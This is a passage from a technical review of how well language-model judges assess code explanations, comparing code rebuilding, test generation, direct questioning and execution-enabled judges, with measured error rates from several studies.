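Orgill, Rice and colleagues (2026) report in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* that GPT-4 was 86% accurate when given examples of graded answers. A much simpler grader, which looked only at pairs of neighbouring words, did about as well. It never saw the code, but learned from hundreds of graded answers which phrases tend to earn a pass. GPT-4's similar accuracy is therefore no evidence that it checked the answers against the code. GPT-4's advantage is that it needs far fewer graded answers for each new question.

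These accuracy figures also don't determine the false acceptance rate. If 40% of the answers were wrong, a grader that was 87% accurate could have accepted anywhere from none to 33% of the wrong ones. The comparison came out in December 2025, but it tested GPT-4, which is several generations old.

### Judges that rebuild the program

Smith and Zilles (2023), in *Code Generation Based Grading*, proposed to replace the judge's opinion with a test result. Their method has four steps:

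1. A teacher chooses a function and writes tests for it.
2. A student explains the function in words.
3. A model writes a new function from the student's explanation, without seeing the original.
4. The tests run on the new function, and the explanation passes if the function does.

The teacher doesn't have to grade any sample answers first. The new function can look different from the original as long as it gives the same results. On answers from past exams in an introductory Python course, the method agreed moderately with human graders. Most of the disagreement arose because it graded low-level and line-by-line descriptions more leniently than they did.

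The method is lenient in this way because a line-by-line description is almost a program already, so the model only has to translate it. The tests can't show whether the student understood what the code was for.

Smith and colleagues added a step to catch line-by-line answers. GPT-4o divides an explanation into segments and matches each one to the lines of code it describes. "It adds up the positive numbers" matches the whole function, while a line-by-line answer splits into several segments. After the researchers dropped segments that covered only the function's first line, this step agreed with human labels 81% of the time (kappa 0.61). GPT-4o judges only the style of the answer, and tests still decide whether the explanation is accurate.

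The 2025 comparison of graders also found rebuilding slightly more lenient than the alternatives. Students who tried several graders liked rebuilding the most. Smith and colleagues extended the method to explanations in Indian languages, in *Explain in Plain Language Questions with Indic Languages* (2024), and to function names, in *ReDefining Code Comprehension* (2025). In the 2025 version, students only have to give the function a good name, and the model writes code from that name.

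### How rebuilding passes wrong explanations and fails good ones

The wrong explanation of `last_items` claims that a request for 0 items returns an empty list. A model asked to write that function could easily produce this:

```python
def last_items(items, n):
    return items[-n:]
```

The code appears to do what the explanation describes, but for n = 0 it returns the whole list, like the original. The two functions give the same result for every whole number n, so no test could distinguish them. The wrong explanation passes because the model makes the same mistake as the person who wrote it.

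A vague explanation can pass because the model fills in the missing details. "Returns items from the end of a list" doesn't say how many items, but the name `last_items` and the parameter `n` make that obvious. Exam questions can avoid this by using names like `foo`. *Unsupervised Evaluation of Code LLMs with Round-Trip Correctness* (2024), which uses rebuilding to test models instead of students, describes a similar problem: the surrounding code can reveal the missing part without any description. One way to check is to have the model write the function without an explanation. If that version also passes, the student's pass is little evidence that the explanation was good.

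Models don't always guess correctly what a flawed description leaves out. In *When Prompts Go Wrong*, Larbi, Bouyousfi and colleagues (2025) made programming tasks incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory. Models were poor at recognising the flawed descriptions and wrote code anyway, and the share of tasks they solved at the first attempt fell by 20 to 40 percentage points. When the researchers removed the word "triangular" from a task to compute the volume of a triangular prism, the model wrote a function that expected the user to supply the area of the base. Rebuilding would therefore catch many vague explanations, though probably fewer when the code does something familiar.

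The method can also fail a good explanation. From the correct explanation of `last_items`, a model might write:

```python
def last_items(items, n):
    if n == 0:
        return items
    return items[len(items) - n:]
```

This code handles 0 correctly but has a new bug. For the list `[7, 8, 9]` and n = 5, `len(items) - n` is −2, so the function returns `[8, 9]` instead of all three items. A test with n = 5 would fail the student for the model's mistake, while a test with n = 50 would not detect the bug.

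Having the model write several versions and accepting the explanation if any of them passes would reduce these failures, but it would also give wrong and vague explanations more chances to pass. Stronger models should introduce fewer bugs, but they may also be better at filling in what a vague explanation leaves out, so using models that write better code won't necessarily lower the false acceptance rate.

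Even a perfect rebuild checks only the results. If a student wrote that `last_items` copies the items one at a time in a loop, the explanation would be wrong about how the function works, but a new function with such a loop could pass every test.

### Rebuilding code from summaries written by models

Dristi and Dwyer (2026), in *SONAR*, apply the same idea to code summaries written by models. Few of the functions in existing datasets come with tests, so they generate inputs automatically and run the original and the rebuilt function on each. The correctness score is the share of inputs on which the two give the same output:

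correctness = (inputs with identical outputs) / (all inputs)

A score like this can hide a rare error. Suppose a model follows the wrong explanation and rebuilds `last_items` so that it returns an empty list for n = 0. If only one of 100 inputs has n = 0 and a non-empty list, the explanation scores 0.99. To catch such errors, a grader has to treat a single difference as a failure, as Smith and Zilles do, and include unusual cases in the inputs.

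The model that rebuilds the code is also given the original function's name and its parameters' names and types. It needs some of this information to write a function that accepts the same inputs, but a descriptive name can reveal the behaviour that the summary was supposed to explain. Replacing the names with neutral ones would remove part of this help.

SONAR's scores agreed with human-checked or otherwise known labels 90% of the time, but that figure also covers conciseness, fluency and abstraction (how far a summary avoids implementation details), so it isn't an accuracy rate for detecting wrong summaries. For code that can't run on its own, the researchers suggest comparing the text of the two programs. This is weaker evidence because programs that look similar can behave differently.

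Dristi and Dwyer also tested which qualities of a summary help other models with four programming tasks. Correctness was most strongly related to success, followed by abstraction, while fluency and conciseness mostly made no significant difference. A judge that rewards fluency would therefore favor a quality of little use to a coding agent. Regenerated code can also be used to cross-check tests written from an explanation.

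### What a wrong pass costs a student

Li, Hsu and colleagues (2023), in *Am I Wrong, or Is the Autograder Wrong?*, studied how an automatic grader's mistakes on these questions affect students. Students who had a wrong answer marked right learned less, largely because they didn't notice the error. Many skimmed or skipped the feedback once they had passed, even though it included model answers, and being marked right seemed to make them reluctant to admit a mistake. Stronger students were worse at spotting these errors, perhaps because they were more confident. Marking right answers wrong did less consistent harm. It reduced learning among students who took part by survey, but not among those the researchers interviewed as they worked.

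Students rarely complain when a grader accepts a wrong answer. When Orgill and colleagues asked 97 students about their experiences with a GPT-4 grader, 27 complained that it was too strict. Only one mentioned that it was too lenient, in answer to a question about positive experiences. A developer who adjusted the grader in response to complaints would probably make it accept more wrong answers.

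Repeated attempts can make a wrong explanation more likely to be accepted. Students in the course that Smith and colleagues studied could try each practice question up to 20 times. If a wrong explanation had a 5% chance of passing each time, and the attempts were independent, a student who kept rewording it would have a 64% chance of getting it accepted within 20 attempts.

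## Tests written from the explanation and run on the code

Tests written from an explanation check it more directly than rebuilding the program does, because they run on the original code. But a model has to write the tests, so a test can also fail because the model made a mistake.

### Testing a comment claim by claim

In *Identifying Inaccurate Descriptions in LLM-generated Code Comments via Test Execution*, Kang, Milliken and Yoo (2024) tried this on comments that models had written for Java methods. They first had three models describe 180 methods each and checked all 540 comments by hand. At least half of StarCoder's comments contained a false statement, as did about a third of GPT-3.5's and a fifth of GPT-4's. According to one comment, a method throws an exception when a certain input isn't positive, but the code returns "not a number".

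GPT-3.5 Turbo (January 2024 version) then wrote tests for its own comments. It received the comment and the method's name and inputs, but not the code, because the code could have influenced the tests. It listed the comment's claims in the form "when this condition holds, the method does that" and wrote three tests for each claim. The researchers ignored any tests that didn't compile and ran the rest.

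They combined the results into a score using Bayes' rule. Let p₁ be the chance that a test passes when the comment is accurate, and p₂ the chance when it is inaccurate. Each pass multiplies the odds that the comment is accurate by p₁/p₂, and each failure multiplies them by (1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂). Taking logarithms and dividing by log(p₁/p₂) gives

score = passes − w × failures, where w = −log[(1 − p₁)/(1 − p₂)] / log(p₁/p₂).

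A higher score means that the comment is more likely to be accurate, and w is the number of passes needed to cancel one failure. If 80% of tests pass for accurate comments and 60% for inaccurate ones, w is 2.4. A comment with four passes and two failures would score 4 − 4.8 = −0.8, which is evidence against it. (The paper prints the fraction for w upside down, but this doesn't affect the results, because the researchers set w by hand.)

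The score worked best when w was above 10, so that it mostly counted failures. The formula treats every test of an inaccurate comment as equally likely to fail, but a comment can make one false claim among many true ones, and then only the tests of that claim should fail.

The score had an AUROC of 0.67 on GPT-3.5's comments and 0.63 on StarCoder's. These figures exclude false statements about intent and references to code that doesn't exist, which the tests weren't meant to catch. With one cut-off, the method accepted 54% of GPT-3.5's inaccurate comments and rejected 28% of its accurate ones. If a third of the comments were wrong, 27% of those accepted would still be wrong.

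Asking GPT-3.5 directly whether the comment and the code agreed worked less well than running the tests. Its answers had no statistically significant relationship with the comments' accuracy, with or without step-by-step reasoning (p = 0.17 and 0.25), whereas the share of tests passed did (p = 0.002). With only 141 comments, the study could have missed a weak relationship between the direct answers and accuracy.

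Some accurate comments failed their tests. Almost all the tests of one comment failed because they needed a data file that didn't exist. Another comment said only that a method was deprecated (due for removal), but the model wrote a test that expected the method to do nothing.

### Recording the behaviour first

A second method writes the tests from the code instead of the explanation. *METAMON* (Lee, An and Yoo, 2025) uses an older tool, EvoSuite, to run the code and write tests that record what it does. A model then judges whether the recorded behaviour fits the documentation. The model doesn't have to predict what the code returns, but it still has to work out what the documentation implies.

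The researchers planted faults in the code of five Java projects and collected 9,482 tests, half of which recorded faulty behaviour. In one of these, a method that should extract the package name "line" from "line.separator" returned "ine". GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023 version) judged each test five times, then a version with the opposite expected result five times. If it accepted "the result is 'ine'", it should have rejected "the result is not 'ine'". The researchers combined the ten answers into a score from −1 to 1 and counted any negative score as a mismatch.

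This caught 48% of the faulty tests with a precision of 0.72, which implies a false acceptance rate of 52% and a false rejection rate of 18%. A stricter cut-off of −0.4 reduced the false rejection rate to under 2% but caught only 20% of the faulty tests. Most of the useful information came from the reversed versions of the tests. When only the original tests were scored, a negative score was no more likely than chance to mean a faulty test.

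The judge missed half the mismatches even though every faulty test showed it an input and a wrong result. Most tests scored zero, either because the model couldn't decide or because its answers cancelled out. The researchers examined 21 faulty tests that the judge had confidently accepted and attributed 16 of these mistakes to poor reasoning. For example, the judge accepted a result that would make one half smaller than one third. GPT-4 did better on such cases, so current models would probably miss fewer.

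### A method that was supposed to ignore case

The wrongly documented text comparison mentioned at the start comes from `startsWithAny`, a method in Apache's commons-lang library that checks whether a text begins with any of several prefixes. According to its documentation, the method ignores case, so "HELLO World!" should match the prefix "hell", but the two don't match. The comparison happens in another method, several calls deeper, so a judge that reads only `startsWithAny` has to guess whether case matters. When Kiecker and colleagues asked gpt-4.1-mini whether the code and documentation were inconsistent, it usually answered no.

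Their tool, CASCADE, checks the documentation in five steps:

1. A model lists the behaviours described in the documentation and writes a test for each.
2. The tests run on the original code. If they don't compile, the model gets three chances to repair them.
3. If every test passes, or the tests still don't compile, CASCADE reports no error.
4. If a test fails, the model writes a new version of the method from the documentation, without seeing the original body.
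5. The same tests run on the new version.

The second version is there to catch bad tests. If the model misread the documentation when it wrote a test, a separately written method will probably fail that test too. Each test has one of four outcomes, shown with examples for `startsWithAny` and averages for all methods.

| Original code | New code | Example of a test | How CASCADE treats it | Average per method |
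|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passes | Passes | "Hello" matches "He" | Ignores it | 5.9 |
| Fails | Fails | "Hello world" doesn't match "He" or "world", because both would have to match | Ignores it as a bad test | 2.0 |
| Fails | Passes | "HELLO World!" matches "hell" | Counts it as evidence of an error | 0.4 |
| Passes | Fails | "Hello" doesn't match "a", but the new code always answers yes | Distrusts the new code and reports no error | 0.3 |

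CASCADE reports an error only if at least one test fails on the original code and passes on the new code, and no test does the reverse. Five in six of the tests that failed on the original code also failed on the new code, so CASCADE ignored them.

The rule about passing tests can also cause CASCADE to miss a real error. Suppose the documentation says that matching ignores case, but the model mistakenly writes a test in which "Hello" must not match "h". The original code, which is case-sensitive, passes this test, and a correct new version fails it. CASCADE would then attribute the failure to a fault in the new version and discard the report, even if another test had exposed the error.

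### Seventy-one errors that developers had corrected

To find real errors, Kiecker and colleagues searched the histories of 28 Java projects for changes to documentation and read 4,474 of those changes. They kept only the ones in which a developer had corrected a false description of a method without changing its code. This left 107 methods, 71 of which could still be compiled and run.

Each wrong description has a corrected version for the same code. A judge that flags both versions may be reacting to something other than the error, such as an unusual method or missing detail. The dataset has 743 other documented methods from the same classes. The researchers assumed these were described correctly because the developers hadn't changed their documentation in the same edit.

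The evaluation compared CASCADE with four direct questions to the same model, gpt-4.1-mini. Two asked whether the code and documentation were consistent, and two asked whether there was an inconsistency. In each pair, one question included only the method and the other included the whole class.

| Method | Wrong descriptions caught | Corrected descriptions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| "Consistent?", method only | 67% | 58% |
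| "Inconsistency?", method only | 54% | 42% |
| "Consistent?", whole class | 46% | 36% |
| "Inconsistency?", whole class | 29% | 19% |
| CASCADE | 21% | 3% |

CASCADE's false acceptance rate was therefore 79%, higher than that of any direct question, but its false rejection rate was by far the lowest.

The two wordings are logically equivalent, so they should have produced the same verdicts. The researchers read the model's explanations to see why they didn't. When asked about consistency, the model often flagged style or missing details about error handling, but when asked about an inconsistency, it tended to look for a specific wrong word or line and flagged less.

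That pattern didn't hold for ordinary methods, so neither wording is reliably stricter. With the other methods added, 10% of the descriptions were wrong. The model wrongly flagged 42% of correct descriptions when asked about consistency and 53% when asked about an inconsistency. Showing it the whole class reduced these rates to 20% and 25%.

A better prompt can improve a reading-only judge much more than reversing the question does. *DocPrism* has Llama-3.1-70B answer separate yes-or-no questions about unimplemented promises, direct contradictions and undocumented code, then discards everything reported under the third. On 52 Python functions, a standard prompt flagged 94% of the descriptions, while this method flagged 14%. The published accuracy and F1 imply that it caught five of the six wrong descriptions and flagged two of the 46 correct ones. Six wrong descriptions are too few to estimate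 the detection rate reliably, but false alarms also fell in a test on 1,991 functions.

### When one description in ten is wrong

In that larger test, *DocPrism* reports confirmed errors in 211 functions, or 11%. The researchers checked only the functions their tool had flagged, so the true share is probably higher. A rate of 10% is therefore plausible for popular open-source projects. The next table takes the error rates measured with the ordinary methods included and applies them to 1,000 descriptions, 100 of which are wrong.

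| Method | Errors caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are right | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Consistent?", method only | 67 | 378 | 15% | 5.9% |
| "Inconsistency?", method only | 54 | 477 | 10% | 9.8% |
| "Consistent?", whole class | 46 | 180 | 20% | 7.0% |
| "Inconsistency?", whole class | 29 | 225 | 11% | 9.5% |
| CASCADE | 21 | 34 | 38% | 8.4% |

A developer who checked every flag from CASCADE would read 55 descriptions to find 21 errors, compared with 445 descriptions to find 67 errors using the first question. CASCADE therefore requires reading less than half as many descriptions per error, but most of its flags are still false. The second question's flags are right 10% of the time, which is no better here than picking descriptions at random.

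A description that CASCADE accepts is only slightly more likely to be correct than one it hasn't checked. Of all the descriptions, 10% are wrong, compared with 8.4% of those it accepts. CASCADE treats a negative result only as a lack of evidence for an error. Anyone who used it as a judge and took "no error found" to mean "correct" would accept about four in five of the wrong descriptions.

The count of false alarms may be too high. CASCADE flagged 31 of the 814 descriptions labelled correct, but 29 of those 31 were among the 743 that the researchers only assumed were correct. If 11% of the 743 were wrong and CASCADE flagged 21% of the wrong ones, its usual rate, about 17 of the 29 would be real errors.

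In a separate trial, the researchers ran CASCADE on existing projects. In the nine projects for which they give counts, it examined 7,756 methods in Java, C# and Rust and flagged 74. The researchers checked the flags by hand and found that 30 (41%) were real mismatches, 17 of which they considered minor. They reported the other 13, and developers have fixed 10. Most of these runs used GPT-4o-mini, an older model.

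In some cases, the code was at fault. For example, a method in Bogus, a C# library that generates test data, is documented as returning a random number between a minimum and a maximum, but it crashed when the minimum was close to the largest number the type can hold. A failed test shows that the code and the explanation disagree, and a developer has to decide which to change.

### What the second filter removed

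The researchers also reported CASCADE's results without its later steps. The next table includes these, along with results from two of the direct questions for comparison. A pair counts as right if the method flagged the wrong description and accepted the corrected one, and as backwards if it did the opposite. The pair counts are recomputed from the published rates and could be off by one, because the published totals are 70 wrong and 72 correct descriptions instead of 71 of each.

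| Method | Errors caught | False alarms | Pairs right | Pairs backwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Inconsistency?", method only | 38 | 30 | 14 | 6 |
| "Consistent?", whole class | 32 | 26 | 17 | 11 |
| Tests alone | 41 | 27 | 22 | 8 |
| Tests and new code | 17 | 3 | 15 | 1 |
| Full CASCADE | 15 | 2 | 13 | 0 |

The tests alone caught 41 errors and raised 27 false alarms. Requiring the new code to pass a failed test removed 24 of the false alarms but also 24 of the correct detections. The rule about passing tests then removed two more correct detections and one more false alarm.

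Without the second filter, a failed test was weak evidence. If the tests alone had the same error rates on 1,000 descriptions, 100 of them wrong, only about 15% of the descriptions they flagged would be wrong, the same as for the simplest direct question. But the false alarm rate was measured on the corrected descriptions and might be lower for ordinary methods.

Stronger models still write many bad tests. In *A Multi-Domain Study on the Effectiveness of LLMs at Writing Property-Based Tests* (Naziri, Qin and colleagues, 2026), Claude Opus 5 wrote tests for ten programs, including the database PostgreSQL and the compiler GCC. A property-based test checks a general rule on many generated inputs instead of a few chosen ones. For `last_items`, the rule could be that the result never has more than n items. For 78% of one tool's tests, the documentation stated the rule being checked.

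One of the two tools in the study wrote tests from the documentation without running them. In a sample of 30 of its distinct failures, only four (13%) exposed a real error. The other tool was an agent that could also read the code, run its tests and revise those it suspected were wrong. Nine of its 30 sampled failures (30%) exposed a real error. The samples are too small to show that the agent was better. The programs are also mature, so real errors are presumably rare, which lowers both shares. Still, the programs' maintainers have confirmed 65 new bugs found through the agent's tests.

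*Agentic Property-Based Testing* (2025), an earlier evaluation of the same agent, reported a higher success rate on Python packages. With Claude Opus 4.1, 28 of 50 sampled reports were real bugs, though the sample excluded the 20% of reports that a model had ranked lowest.

### Why tests miss errors

According to Kiecker and colleagues, CASCADE's misses came mostly from tests that didn't compile and tests that lacked the input needed to expose the error. Some tests didn't compile because the model used a function or field that didn't exist, others because it broke a Java rule about handling exceptions. CASCADE reports no error in these cases, so it accepts the explanation because of a technical failure. A judge could avoid this by answering "unable to check".

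Missing inputs are harder to notice, because the tests run and pass. In *PBT-Bench*, Jing, Wang and colleagues (2026) found this kind of mistake in newer models. They planted 365 bugs in 40 Python libraries and had agents write property-based tests from the documentation. In a sample of failures, 31% came from tests that discarded the inputs that would have triggered the bug, and another 31% from tests whose range of values didn't include them.

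The agents still found 42% to 83% of the bugs, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the most, and Claude Opus 4.8 found 81%. When prompted only to write a failing test, Opus 4.8 found 39%, because it usually stopped after exposing one bug. Nearly all of the difference came from telling it to use property-based tests and cover the whole specification. A judge that has to list every false claim in an explanation, rather than find just one, needs the same instruction.

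These rates are probably too high for ordinary explanations, since the researchers chose only bugs that a property-based test could expose. They also gave an agent credit for any test that failed on the faulty code and passed on the repaired version, and did not penalise it for other tests that failed without revealing a bug. *TestExplora* (2026) reports a best success rate of about 16% on 2,389 tasks from real projects, for tests written with documentation as the source of truth.

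Some claims can't be usefully tested. Kang and colleagues describe a comment that said a method accepts any compression method in a certain list. The developers supported only some of those compression methods, but neither the method nor its class showed this. Claims about the purpose of a change have the same problem. Other claims are about behaviour that is rarely visible when a program runs. Naziri and colleagues give the example of cronie, which runs scheduled jobs. A test has to exceed one of cronie's limits to show how it reads a line of its schedule.

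A shared misunderstanding affects the two stages of CASCADE differently. The first stage is fairly well protected because the explanation supplies the expected result. Even a model that believes `items[-0:]` is an empty list can turn the wrong explanation of `last_items` into a correct test.

The misunderstanding can cause CASCADE to miss the error in the second stage. If the model rebuilds the function as `return items[-n:]`, repeating the mistake described in the previous section, the new version also fails the test, so CASCADE treats the test as bad and accepts the explanation. If the model handled 0 separately, its version would pass and CASCADE would report the error. Using different models for the tests and the new code might help, but only if they don't make the same mistake.

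Shared assumptions can also cause false alarms. In both of CASCADE's false alarms on corrected descriptions, the documentation left something unspecified, and the model made the same wrong assumption about it in the test and in the new code. Agreement between the test and the new code is weaker evidence than if different people had written them.

### Whether the tests caught more errors

Full CASCADE caught fewer errors than any of the four direct questions, but developers can trust its reports more. Strictness alone doesn't explain this. When the researchers counted a description as wrong only if all four direct questions flagged it, they caught 10% of the errors and flagged 8% of the corrected descriptions, which is barely better than chance. CASCADE caught twice as many errors and raised less than half as many false alarms.

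The tests alone may also have helped the model find errors. It caught 41 errors with the tests, compared with 38 and 32 with the two direct questions that produced similar numbers of false alarms. It also got 22 pairs right with the tests, compared with 14 and 17 with those questions. With about 70 pairs, these gaps could be due to chance. With the simplest question, the model caught 47 errors but also flagged most of the corrected descriptions.

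The comparison covers one small model from 2025 and four plain questions. A more careful reading-only judge might be as trustworthy as CASCADE. On 1,991 real functions, 63% of *DocPrism*'s flags were right, compared with 38% to 41% of CASCADE's on other code. The two studies used different projects and different definitions of an error, and neither tested the other's tool. Running both tools on the same functions would show whether the tests add anything that a better prompt can't.

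## Judges that can run code before they decide

CASCADE applies the same steps to every method, whereas a judge with execution access can choose what to run, if anything, before it gives a verdict. Most experiments with such judges have them assess programs, so the results are only indirect evidence of how well they assess explanations.

Judges that only read code have much room for improvement. *MintEval* (2026) had models write trading programs from instructions and checked whether each program took the same actions as a reference program. Claude Sonnet 4, which only read the code, accepted all 175 of the faulty programs it judged. It rejected all seven programs that *MintEval* had paired with an unrelated instruction, so it could recognise when a program followed the wrong strategy, but it missed faults in programs that followed the right one. *DevBench* (2026) found a similar weakness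 in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Of 31 code completions that the model scored much higher than people did, 19 looked plausible but had subtle faults, such as off-by-one boundaries.

A judge that sees many attempts at a problem has more chances to accept a wrong one. In *Impossible Code, Barely Changed Score* (2026), two models damaged by further training wrote 128 programs for each problem. A strong judge accepted at least one program for about 95% of the problems, but running the programs found a correct one for only about 30% of them.

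### Choosing between search and execution

Findeis, Weers and colleagues (2025), in *Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?*, gave judges three tools: a web search for checking facts, a code interpreter, and a second interpreter with instructions to check mathematics. The judges compared two answers to the same question and picked the better one, in three steps:

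1. A model answers set questions about each answer, such as whether running code might help.
2. The system runs each tool that seems useful. The code tool treats the program as a student's work, writes tests for it, runs them and reports a conclusion.
3. A model sees both answers and the tools' reports, and picks one.

If no tool seems useful for either answer, an ordinary judge decides. If a tool seems useful for only one answer, the system chooses at random between the ordinary judge and the tools.

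The coding test used 310 hard programming-contest problems that came with a correct solution. GPT-4 (June 2023 version) wrote solutions until there was a failing one for every problem. Judges always saw one right program and one wrong one, so guessing would have earned 50%. The table shows how often judges picked the right answer, along with results from two other subjects.

| Answers compared | Ordinary judge | Without tools | With tools |
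|---|---|---|---|
| Contest programs | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 31% | 71% |
| Contest programs | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| Mathematics (RewardMATH) | GPT-4o, detailed prompt | 88% | 93% |

A review by He and colleagues cites this study as showing that agreement rose from below 42% to about 72%. Both figures match the paper, but 42% is the score of the best ordinary judge on the contest programs, and the others scored as low as 26%. The judge with the detailed prompt rose from 38% to 72%.

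That rise overstates how much better the judge became at finding errors. Every ordinary judge did worse than guessing because it tended to prefer GPT-4's program, which was always the wrong one. Findeis and colleagues suggest self-preference as a possible cause. Reversing the verdicts of the judge that scored 38% would have raised its score to about 62%. With tools, the judge still picked the wrong program in 28% of pairs.

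Tools did not always help. On 116 school mathematics problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, GPT-4o with the detailed prompt and no tools beat every version with tools. On easy programming problems, where GPT-4-class judges were already over 97% accurate, tools lowered accuracy by up to 9 percentage points, perhaps because running the code introduced new errors. On general chat and safety questions, accuracy fell by less than 2 points. In nine of the 30 failures that the researchers examined on those questions, the system had chosen an unsuitable tool. For example, it checked the facts in answers to a dangerous request when the better answer was a refusal.

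A code explanation could cause the same kind of mistake. The code tool is meant for answers that contain code, but an explanation is prose full of factual statements, so the system might search the web for a claim it could settle by calling the function.

### Judges that inspect a whole project

*An Agent-based Evaluation Framework for Complex Code Generation* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) presents CodeVisionary, a judge built on GPT-4o that can take a wider range of actions. It installs what the program needs, splits the task into requirements and plans how to check each one. It can then run the program, write unit tests, use a tool that finds suspicious code without running it, take screenshots, click through a web page, search the web or just read the code. Three copies of the model discuss the findings and agree on a score from 0 to 4, or average their scores if they still disagree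 after four rounds.

The researchers tested CodeVisionary on 363 answers to hard coding tasks in 23 programming languages, which experts had also scored. Its scores correlated with the experts' at 0.30. The best of three reading-only methods, which also used GPT-4o, reached 0.08. When the researchers stopped CodeVisionary from running code and tests, its correlation fell to 0.21, so a little under half of its advantage depended on execution. On a set of shorter Python tasks, it was about level with the best reading-only method.

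In one published example, a judge that only read the code gave full marks to a C program that lacked a line it needed to compile. In another, the judge marked down a correct program because it used a feature of Python 3.14 that the judge believed did not exist. Running the code can correct both errors. But a correlation of 0.30 is still low, and the scores cover clarity as well as correctness, so they don't measure the false acceptance rate.

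*Agent-as-a-Judge* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is often grouped with these systems, and He and colleagues describe it as having a module for code execution. However, none of the eight modules the paper lists runs code. The judge maps a project's files, finds the ones relevant to a requirement and reads them. In some tests it also reads logs of what the coding agent did.

Three experts agreed on whether three coding agents had met each of the 365 requirements in 55 tasks. The table compares how the agent judge and a plain judge assessed the work of one of these agents, OpenHands. The error rates are calculated from the published percentages of requirements accepted and of judgments that matched the experts'.

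| Judge | Unmet requirements accepted | Met requirements rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Plain judge, no logs | 7% | 83% |
| Agent judge, no logs | 8% | 11% |
| Plain judge, with logs | 26% | 34% |
| Agent judge, with logs | 9% | 11% |

Without logs, the agent judge agreed with the experts on 90% of requirements, compared with 60% for the plain judge. The entire gain came from rejecting fewer requirements that had been met. The plain judge accepted slightly fewer unmet requirements, but only because it rejected nearly everything. Logs made the plain judge much more lenient but hardly changed the agent judge's error rates.

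The modules that helped the judge navigate the project mattered most. Agreement was 65% for a version that could only answer the question, 76% when it also had a map of the project, 82% when it could also read files, and 90% when it could also locate the relevant file. A memory of earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one wrong verdict could lead to others.

### Judges that don't use their tools

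Judges that can run code often just read it instead. Across its 363 assessments, CodeVisionary ran programs 210 times and unit tests 84 times, but judged by reading alone 652 times. When Findeis and colleagues gave GPT-4o a code interpreter and web search without their three-step procedure, they saw no notable improvement on any of four datasets.

Newer models do the same. Abdul-Muumin, Amiri Golilarz and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing History Is Not Enough*, had judges assess answers from simulation programs that models had written. One question was when a loan application would finish if the applicant completed a form in one second instead of a day. The program had reproduced all the past records perfectly, but it assumed every applicant took one day, so its answer was a day late. Changing the time for another applicant would have exposed the fault, because the program's output would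 have stayed the same.

The researchers gave judges up to eight turns in which to run such programs, without telling them how to test. Claude Haiku 5.5 ran the program in only 41.8% of cases and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 11 of 50. When the researchers made Haiku accept about as many answers as their own testing tool did, 1.4% of the answers it accepted were wrong, compared with 1.1% for a Haiku judge that could only read. There is no sign that access to the program helped, but these figures don't show that it did harm either, because the two Haiku judges assessed different numbers of answers and few of those answers were wrong.

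The researchers' tool, Vouch, always runs tests aimed at the kind of change in the question. It accepted only 5 of 277 wrong answers and declined 430 of 6,075 correct ones (7%). The judge could have run the same tests, but nothing led it to do so.

Running the code can also mislead a judge. *Solver to System* tested how well two Gemini models judged whether physics simulations were valid. The models judged first by reading alone, then after taking up to six actions, such as running the simulation or analysing its output. The actions raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's accuracy by 9.3 percentage points when it answered without reasoning first. Gemini 3.7 Flash, at its higher reasoning setting, was 93% accurate from reading alone and gained 1.9 points.

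The researchers also replaced the comments in some programs with comments from a different kind of simulation. After running these programs, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning accepted only 25% of the valid ones and reversed some correct verdicts. Gemini 3.7 Flash never reversed a correct verdict.

This comparison nearly isolates the effect of running the code, because the same model judged the same program before and after running it. But there was no control in which the model judged the program twice without running it, so part of the gain may have come from judging the program a second time.

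### What should carry over to explanations

Running code should help a judge most with claims about what the code returns or when it raises an error. To check either a program or an explanation of one, the judge has to choose an input, work out the expected result and compare it with the actual result. The expected result comes from the requirement when the judge is checking a program, and from the explanation itself when it is checking an explanation.

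The table applies this to claims that someone might make about `last_items`.

| Claim | What running the code can show |
|---|---|
| A request for 0 items returns an empty list | One run with n = 0 and a non-empty list disproves it |
| A negative n raises an error | One run with the list `[7, 8, 9]` and n = −1 disproves it, because the code returns `[8, 9]` |
| The function never changes the original list | Runs could disprove it but can't prove it |
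| The function copies the items one at a time in a loop | Very little, because the results would be the same |
| The function exists to show a user's latest messages | Nothing |

Running code may still help less with explanations than with contest programs. Contest problems usually list sample inputs with the correct outputs, so a judge can begin testing without working out any answers, but explanations come without such samples. Incorrect contest programs may also fail on many inputs, whereas the wrong explanation of `last_items` fails only for n = 0. A judge that tested only other values might accept that explanation with more confidence than it had before running the code.

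The closest evidence comes from Kiecker and colleagues. In their study, tests alone caught somewhat more errors than direct questions did, with a similar number of false alarms. That gain was much smaller than the one Findeis and colleagues found and could be due to chance.

Running code only partly checks a claim about what caused a failure. The run shows the symptom, but a judge can still attribute it to the wrong line, as Gemini 2.5 Flash often did with the physics simulations. To test a diagnosis, the judge has to change the suspected line and see whether the failure disappears. Even if it does, a different change might also have fixed it.

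Running code can't show why a programmer made a change or chose one design over another. A judge that can also search the project might find a written reason, or the definition of a function that the code calls. The gains that Zhuge and colleagues measured may therefore apply to more kinds of claims than the gains from running code do.

Completeness is even harder to judge. Zhuge and colleagues' judge had a list of requirements to check, but nobody supplies a list of what an explanation should mention. A judge could run the code on varied inputs and look for behaviour that the explanation leaves out, but it would still have to decide which omissions matter, because running the code wouldn't show that.

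### The experiment that is missing

No published experiment appears to compare the same judge's assessments of the same code explanations with and without execution access. *Solver to System* makes that comparison for the validity of programs, and Kiecker and colleagues compare direct questions with a fixed procedure.

A suitable experiment would start with functions that run and with explanations that contain a single known error, each paired with a corrected version. The errors should include ones that models made on their own. Researchers would sort them by type, such as outputs, exceptions, causes and purposes, and record an input that exposes each error about behaviour. The same model would then judge every explanation under four conditions:

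- It reads the code and gives a verdict.
- It reads the code, gives a verdict and then reconsiders, with as much time as the judges that can run code.
- It may run code if it wants to.
- It has to list the claims about behaviour and run at least one test of each.

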